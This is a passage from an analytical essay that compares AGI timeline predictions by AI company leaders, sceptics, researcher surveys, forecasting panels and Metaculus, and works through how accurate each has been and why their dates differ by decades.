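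This miss would partly support Anthropic's AGI forecast, because its models improved quickly while using much less power per run than it expected. But it also means that Anthropic misjudged how much hardware it would need for one run by 2027, and companies should be best at predicting this kind of steady, routine work.

### Older forecasts that are still open

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has kept almost the same AGI forecast for more than 15 years. In 2011 he wrote that he was again leaving it unchanged, with 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the average. Since 2023 he has described it as a 50% chance of AGI by 2028.

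Legg's curve was lognormal, a shape that rises quickly and has a long tail of later dates. If the curve starts in 2011, it gives even odds of AGI by around 2027, a chance of more than 40% that AGI arrives after 2028, and a chance of about 10% that it arrives after 2037. The absence of AGI at the end of 2028 would therefore not by itself prove Legg wrong.

He has also made clear that he means "minimal" AGI, an agent that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can, which is an easier target than Hassabis's or Amodei's. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), including Legg, consider AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. They say they are "highly uncertain" about when such AI will arrive but find it plausible by 2030.

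Legg deserves credit for choosing a date long before language models worked and not changing it. He based it largely on trends in computing power, so if it proves right, that would support the idea that compute matters most. But dozens of published dates are spread over a century, so at least one was bound to look good by now, and Legg's gets more attention because it does.

Kurzweil has predicted for decades that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that he was right. They agreed on detailed terms that meet almost every requirement for a fair score. Three judges, not including Kurzweil or Kapor, interview each candidate for two hours. In a 2025 study by Jones and Bergen, people took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, but their conversations lasted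 only five minutes, so Kurzweil hasn't won yet.

In 2007, Amodei told a friend that the Singularity, the point at which AI surpasses the human brain, would arrive by 2040, according to a *New York Times* report cited in Daily Caller News Foundation's *Mind-Merging With Machines By 2040 Was Reportedly Once The Plan*. He was a doctoral student then, so he believed in superhuman AI before he needed investors. He has more recently forecast earlier dates, which investors may or may not have influenced.

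### Where company leaders tend to go wrong

AI company leaders have been most accurate on narrow claims about what models will be able to do. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from much smaller training runs. In a 2021 essay, Sam Altman correctly predicted that AI would read legal documents and give medical advice. He was too cautious in putting new scientific discoveries by machines more than a decade away, since AI already contributes to them five years later.

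They have done worse on claims about jobs and finished products. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who worked part-time at Google, said in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. In 2025, US hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places. Hinton told *The New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only reading images. Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, decide which scans to order and take legal responsibility for the results.

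Armstrong and Sotala note that experts judge well when they get quick feedback and badly when they don't, which explains this difference. An AI company sees new test scores every week, so its researchers learn how fast models improve. They don't get weekly feedback on how long hospitals take to change, or on how close a model is to AGI, since nobody has built one to compare it with.

It also matters whether a claim was late or wrong. Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla began its service in June 2025 with a small fleet and an employee in each car. Part of his claim was arguably late rather than wrong, because the service now exists, but the million robotaxis still don't. Musk's claims about AI smarter than any human have been wrong so far, and could be called late only if such AI arrives.

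Late predictions allow a very rough estimate of how much to stretch a date:

| Prediction | Expected wait | Actual wait | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell on chess, 1957 | 10 years | 40 years | 4 |
| Musk on robotaxis, 2019 | Up to 20 months | 74 months for a small service | 3.7 |
| Amodei on 90% of code, 2025 | Up to 6 months | More than 14 months for merged code at Anthropic | More than 2.3 |

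In February 2026, Amodei expected powerful AI in one to three years. Multiplying the midpoint, two years, by 2.3 to 4 gives about five to eight years, or roughly 2030 to 2034. This is an illustration, not a forecast. I would expect the three cases to give large factors, since the table wouldn't include a prediction that came true on time.

### How the sceptics have done

Sceptics make dated predictions less often, but some have, and the same rules apply to them.

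| Speaker | Claim | Said | Due | Outcome | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves with the table | January 2022 | No date | Wrong within about a year | Anyone who asked ChatGPT |
| Bryan Caplan, economist | No AI will get A's on five of six of his exams | January 2023 | January 2029 | Open, but GPT-4 got an A in March 2023 | Caplan, who graded it |
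| LeCun | AI won't be smarter than any human in 2025 | March 2024 | End of 2025 | Right | Musk, implicitly |
| Marcus | No "massive advance", and no robust solution to AI's false statements | March 2024 | End of 2024 | Second part right, first disputed | No formal judge |
| Marcus | No AGI, and agents that are heavily promoted but "far from reliable" | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Right | METR's tests and Karpathy |
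| Greenblatt | METR's trend will reach about 16 hours | November 2025 | End of 2026 | Too slow | METR |

The earliest sceptic on record, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, argued in 1965, the same year as Simon's prediction, that early successes on simple problems wouldn't extend to general intelligence. He was right for decades. But he also mocked the chess programs of the time for losing to a ten-year-old, and in 1967 he lost to a newer program. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines his argument and four other famous predictions. It concludes that experts are generally overconfident, with examples from both sides of the debate.

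LeCun's mistakes have mostly concerned what language models can't do. In 2023 he argued that long answers are doomed because errors build up. If a model has a chance *e* of going wrong at each token, then the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is entirely correct is

*P* = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

LeCun's calculation implies that a model with an error rate of one in a thousand tokens would get a 1,000-token answer right 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer right less than 0.01% of the time. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that a model can never notice and fix a mistake. Reasoning models often do, and they usually get better results when they write more, whereas the calculation predicts worse results.

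Marcus's most famous claim is the title of his March 2022 essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". It had no date or test, so it fails the first two requirements, as do many claims that AGI is near. Read as a prediction that models would soon stop improving, it was badly wrong. Marcus says he meant only that bigger models wouldn't fix unreliable reasoning and made-up facts, and he was right about that for several years. His claim that 2024 would bring no massive advance is also hard to settle, because o1 arrived that September and began the shift to reasoning models.

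Marcus's dated predictions have been more accurate than Musk's, though it is easy to predict that AGI won't arrive this year. Someone who had done so every year since 1956 would have a nearly perfect record, but we couldn't use it to work out when AGI will arrive. Caplan took a bigger risk by making a six-year bet against AI's performance on his exams. He had won all his earlier public bets that had come due, and he thought AI was overrated after ChatGPT got a D. Two months into the bet, he gave GPT-4 an A.

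The sceptics tend to make the opposite mistake to the company leaders. They have been good at predicting that AGI, reliable agents and mass unemployment wouldn't come on schedule, but within a few years language models could do much of what they had called impossible.

A bet that Marcus made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, will be a better test of both sides. They bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. The proof task looks closest, since OpenAI has already published many results with proofs in that form. It will be harder to judge whether a book is worthy of a Pulitzer.

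## What outside experts and forecasters expect

Surveys and forecasting panels collect predictions from hundreds of people, most of whom have less of their reputation tied to the answer than company leaders and their best-known critics do. These forecasts for when AI will reach or come near human level range from 2027 to 2098.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Critics of the companies often cite a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. About 76% of its 475 respondents, most of them academics, thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That figure is the share of respondents with doubts, not the probability that scaling will fail. The question also didn't specify a date, so someone who expected a new method in 2027 and AGI in 2028 could have answered "very unlikely". The result counts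 against Amodei's view that clever new methods matter little, but it is almost no evidence about when AGI will arrive.

In December 2024, AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, emailed survey invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% responded, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. They gave a 50% chance that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist by 2042, according to Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The term means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Asked the same question in earlier surveys, researchers gave 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

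The survey's response rate was 10%, and people with strong views about AGI may have been more likely to answer. The survey's leader argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that critics underestimate how robust the method is. In the 2023 round, most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is reassuring, but those who answered within each group could still have different opinions from those who didn't. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its sample.

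Researchers' dates haven't always moved closer. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 296 researchers, mostly in late 2019, and found a 50% date of 2060, almost the same as in 2016. The combined date of 49 people who had also answered in 2016 moved from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people the change could be chance.

The news site Cybernews ran a more recent but much smaller survey of 103 researchers in October 2026. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. Yet 52% thought that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% of respondents believe both that a breakthrough is necessary and that AGI is here or less than about five years away. With so few respondents, the 22% could easily be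 off by eight points even if the sample were random.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry. It puts the same questions to superforecasters, generalists who have done unusually well at predicting past events. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, it asked both groups about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

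- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labor.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

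Panelists who expect AGI decades from now may still think AI is important. Experts see a 35% chance that AI will matter about as much as electricity by 2040, a 24% chance that it will matter as much as agriculture, and an 11% chance that it will be comparable to the rise of humans. Superforecasters had raised their estimates of AI's impact noticeably since the previous summer, and experts had raised theirs a little.

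*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's early forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. About half of the variation in those forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, so even a panelist whose best guess is 2050 may take a much earlier date seriously.

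### Metaculus and the AI Futures Project

In late July 2026, Metaculus listed a median forecast of August 2028 for the first "weakly general" AI, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the first general AI, from about 1,900. To count as weakly general, a single system must, among other things, pass a form of the Turing test, do well on a school math exam and learn an old video game. The general AI question also requires the system to assemble a model car with a robot.

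Metaculus forecasters once thought AGI was about 50 years away. By 2025 they thought it was about five years away, even on questions that involve robots, according to RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. If that rounded figure is right, by July 2026 they had pushed their date for the harder question about two years later, while Hassabis was moving his earlier.

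The AI Futures Project, the small group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts some of the earliest dates for AGI. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Lifland says the scenario's timeline was similar to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. He also points out that a detailed scenario is less likely to come true than a vague one.

The group has since moved its forecasts both later and earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

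In August, the group acknowledged serious weaknesses in its method, which relied on METR's time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that it is unclear what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. They assume that the speedup minus one doubles at a steady rate:

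*u* = 1 + (*u*₀ − 1) × 2^(*t* ÷ *d*)

Here *u*₀ is the speedup today, *t* the time from now and *d* the doubling time. If AI now makes engineers twice as fast and the doubling time is six months, they will be three times as fast in six months, five times in a year and nine times in 18 months.

The result depends heavily on today's speedup, which nobody measures well. Anthropic's researchers estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) says this is probably too high. With a six-month doubling time, starting from a speedup of 4 instead of 1.5 brings every later milestone forward by more than 15 months.

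METR's November report on Anthropic changed the group's forecast much more. In August, Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, had given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. A company using only this AI would do better than one with the world's best human researchers and no AI. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially.

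They calculate from METR's estimates that AI is making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Their own forecast moved by about a year or more. If Anthropic's pace has risen by a factor of only 1.3, the low end of what METR considers unsurprising, the same calculation gives a speedup from AI of about 1.2 times. They published quickly and warned that their modeling might contain errors, but doubted that any errors would change the main conclusions.

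Others changed their views less. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks many of them should have changed their minds months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing how fast their work was going.

### Why the dates differ by decades

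The table gives the date by which each group sees a 50% chance of the event, except for the AI Futures Project, which only called the event likely.

| Forecasters | When they answered | What they were forecasting | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' respondents | Mostly late 2019 | Machines better than the typical paid worker at over 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 |
| AI Impacts' respondents | December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 |
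| AI Impacts' respondents | December 2024 | Machines able to take over every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agreeing that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus users | By July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
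| Metaculus users | By July 2026 | General AI, including robotics | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

**Definitions** explain part of the spread in forecasts. A superhuman AI researcher might be unable to run a hospital, and a system that meets the easier Metaculus test might not be able to hold down any job. But stricter definitions don't always come with later dates. AI Impacts asked about machines that can do every task, including physical ones, more cheaply than people. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI seems easier to meet, because it excludes physical work and lets the system fail to outperform people on a tenth of the other tasks and cost five times as much as they do. Yet its date is eight years later, even though its respondents were surveyed more than a year after those of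 AI Impacts and had seen much better AI.

One reason may be that the institute asked when most panelists will *agree* that AGI exists, which people could dispute for years after a system meets the definition. A similar question caused trouble in an earlier round. Panelists estimated how many of their colleagues would later choose each of three scenarios as closest to reality, and the institute reported the answers as if they were the scenarios' probabilities. If everyone is sure that progress will be moderate but expects 20% of panelists to call it rapid, the answer for rapid progress is 20% even though nobody thinks it will happen. The institute corrected its report after readers objected, according to a discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

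**The wording of a question** can matter even more. AI Impacts' date for when machines could do every occupation is 56 years later than its date for every task, even though a machine that can do every task can also do every occupation. RAND suggests that the question about occupations also requires companies to deploy the machines, but AI Impacts asks only when machines *could* do the jobs. The survey's researchers say they don't know why the gap is so large. Thinking about particular jobs may remind people of difficulties they overlook when asked about "every task". Whatever the cause, the gap suggests that many respondents don't have a firm date in mind until someone asks.

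Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect. They asked some respondents for the chance of human-level AI within 10, 20 and 50 years, and others for the number of years until that chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The second wording produced timelines that were 57% shorter. At that rate, a group that would predict human-level AI in 40 years under the first wording would predict it in about 17 years under the second.

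**Conditions attached to a forecast** are easy to lose in a headline. The Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050 applies only if panelists agree on AGI before 2100. To remove that condition, multiply each chance by 80%:

- by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

The unconditional chance reaches 50% around 2057, about seven years later than the date people quote. This is approximate, because the 80% and the dates are medians from separate questions. The AI Futures forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, which matters now because OpenAI and Anthropic have both recently paused some of their work.

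The timing of a survey matters because opinion can change quickly. In 2023, after ChatGPT came out, AI Impacts' respondents gave a date 12 years earlier than they had in 2022. The 2042 date is from December 2024, although AI Impacts didn't publish it until September 2026. Those respondents hadn't seen GPT-5 or Astra, and no one on the Forecasting Research Institute's spring panel had seen METR's report on Anthropic.

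Forecasts also depend on who is asked. People join the AI Futures Project because they think very powerful AI may arrive soon, while academic researchers have reasons to avoid such claims. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic AI researcher, explains that researchers became wary of prediction after the field got a bad reputation for earlier promises it couldn't keep. That wariness may be fading, since the same paper says researchers now find it very hard to name a concrete task that AI surely won't be able to do soon.

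### How accurate the forecasters have been

None of the AGI dates in the table has arrived, so these groups can't yet be judged in the best way, by scoring those forecasts. Narrower events have often happened sooner than the groups predicted.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI reached that level in July 2025. The forecasts have Brier scores of 0.84 and 0.95, much worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. The superforecasters' skill at predicting elections and wars didn't help them here, though a single event can't show who forecasts better in general.

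The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The institute asked its spring 2026 panel how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% success on METR's tests by the end of the year, and the forecast shows the size of the underestimate.

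1. On April 20, when the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours.
2. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of December. Reaching that takes log₂(3.4 ÷ 1.5), or about 1.18 doublings, in 8.4 months, which is one doubling every seven months.
3. On May 8, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. That was 84% of the expected increase, 18 days after the survey opened.

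The forecast could still turn out to be right if METR publishes nothing much longer by the end of December. The panelists' error also came partly from not having METR's measurement of an early version of Mythos, which it had already tested in March.

Their forecast for later years is harder to defend. The median expert didn't expect an eight-hour horizon at 80% success until 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes only 1.23 doublings, so the forecast implies one doubling every two and a half to three years, after one every seven months in 2026. Progress might slow that sharply if compute growth stalls, but in the spring of 2026 there was no sign of it. Superforecasters expected the eight-hour horizon sooner, in 2028.

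Mathematics may provide another example. In Murphy and colleagues' report, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is about 6% a year. If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, announced in November 2026 holds up and Claude contributed substantially to it, the forecast outcome came after about a year.

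In August 2025, experts gave a 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that AI would soon make six years' worth of normal progress in two, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. METR's estimate for Anthropic is a doubling of the normal pace, which is less than the tripling in that forecast and covers only one company. The 8% estimate now looks low, though neither forecast has been proven wrong.

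The AI Futures Project has erred in the opposite direction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario's numbers with what happened in 2025 and found progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a change predicted to take 13 months takes 20. By July 2026, with more data, they put the pace at about 75%. They graded their own work, but in the original comparison they favored the less flattering of two results. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, and they explained why they trusted that figure less.

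Expert panels have underestimated how quickly AI would improve on benchmarks, while the best-known fast scenario has overestimated the pace of progress. The panels' error supports the companies' claims less than it seems to, because forecasters who underestimate AI's progress on math contests and coding tests don't necessarily underestimate how soon it will outperform lawyers, engineers and managers at their whole jobs. High benchmark scores have so far been a poor guide to reliability in everyday work.

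### Independence and access

Most of these outsiders don't profit if investors believe AGI is near, but they can't see what company researchers see, including the models that Anthropic and OpenAI have trained but not released.

The outside experts with the most access to AI companies are also the least independent of them. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic is giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's, but at its own discretion. Critics doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, has warned that a disaster could come within six months.

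Outsiders also influence one another. Mother Jones describes AI safety as a small world and notes that Christiano and Cotra are married. In November, many people in that world moved their AGI forecasts earlier, largely in response to the same METR report, whose most important evidence was redacted. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than the same number of separate investigations would be. RAND argues that earlier dates across surveys, prediction markets and compute models strengthen the case that AGI is getting closer. They do to some extent, but people using all three methods watch the same model releases and read each other's work.

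Outsiders' lack of inside access can't explain most of the gap between their forecasts and the companies'. Unreleased models are usually only months ahead of public ones. METR's report gave outsiders some idea of what was happening inside Anthropic, and it moved the AI Futures Project's forecast by about a year or more. The forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts differ from Amodei's by more than 20 years. Most of that difference must come from how the two sides interpret public evidence and what they count as AGI.

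### How far to move from the companies' dates

Under a demanding definition of AGI, outside opinion is a good reason not to treat the companies' dates as likely. The institute's experts put the unconditional probability at about 20% by 2039. If that probability is spread evenly over the years, it comes to about 4% by the end of 2028. Amodei gives roughly even odds that his "country of geniuses", which is at least as demanding, will arrive by about the end of 2028.

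Someone who trusted the expert panel and company leaders equally could average 4% and 50% to get 27%. Another common method is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds here are 0.042 and 1, so their geometric mean is about 0.2, or a 17% chance. Both results are well below 50% but several times what the median expert's answers imply. The panel has expected slower progress on benchmarks than occurred, which is a reason to go higher, while company leaders' record on general predictions is a reason to go lower.

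Readers who define AGI more as Brockman does, as uneven and computer-based, have less reason to doubt the companies' dates. Metaculus forecasters expected their easier milestone in August 2028, within the range Brockman gave in the spring. More than a fifth of the researchers in the small Cybernews survey thought AGI already existed.
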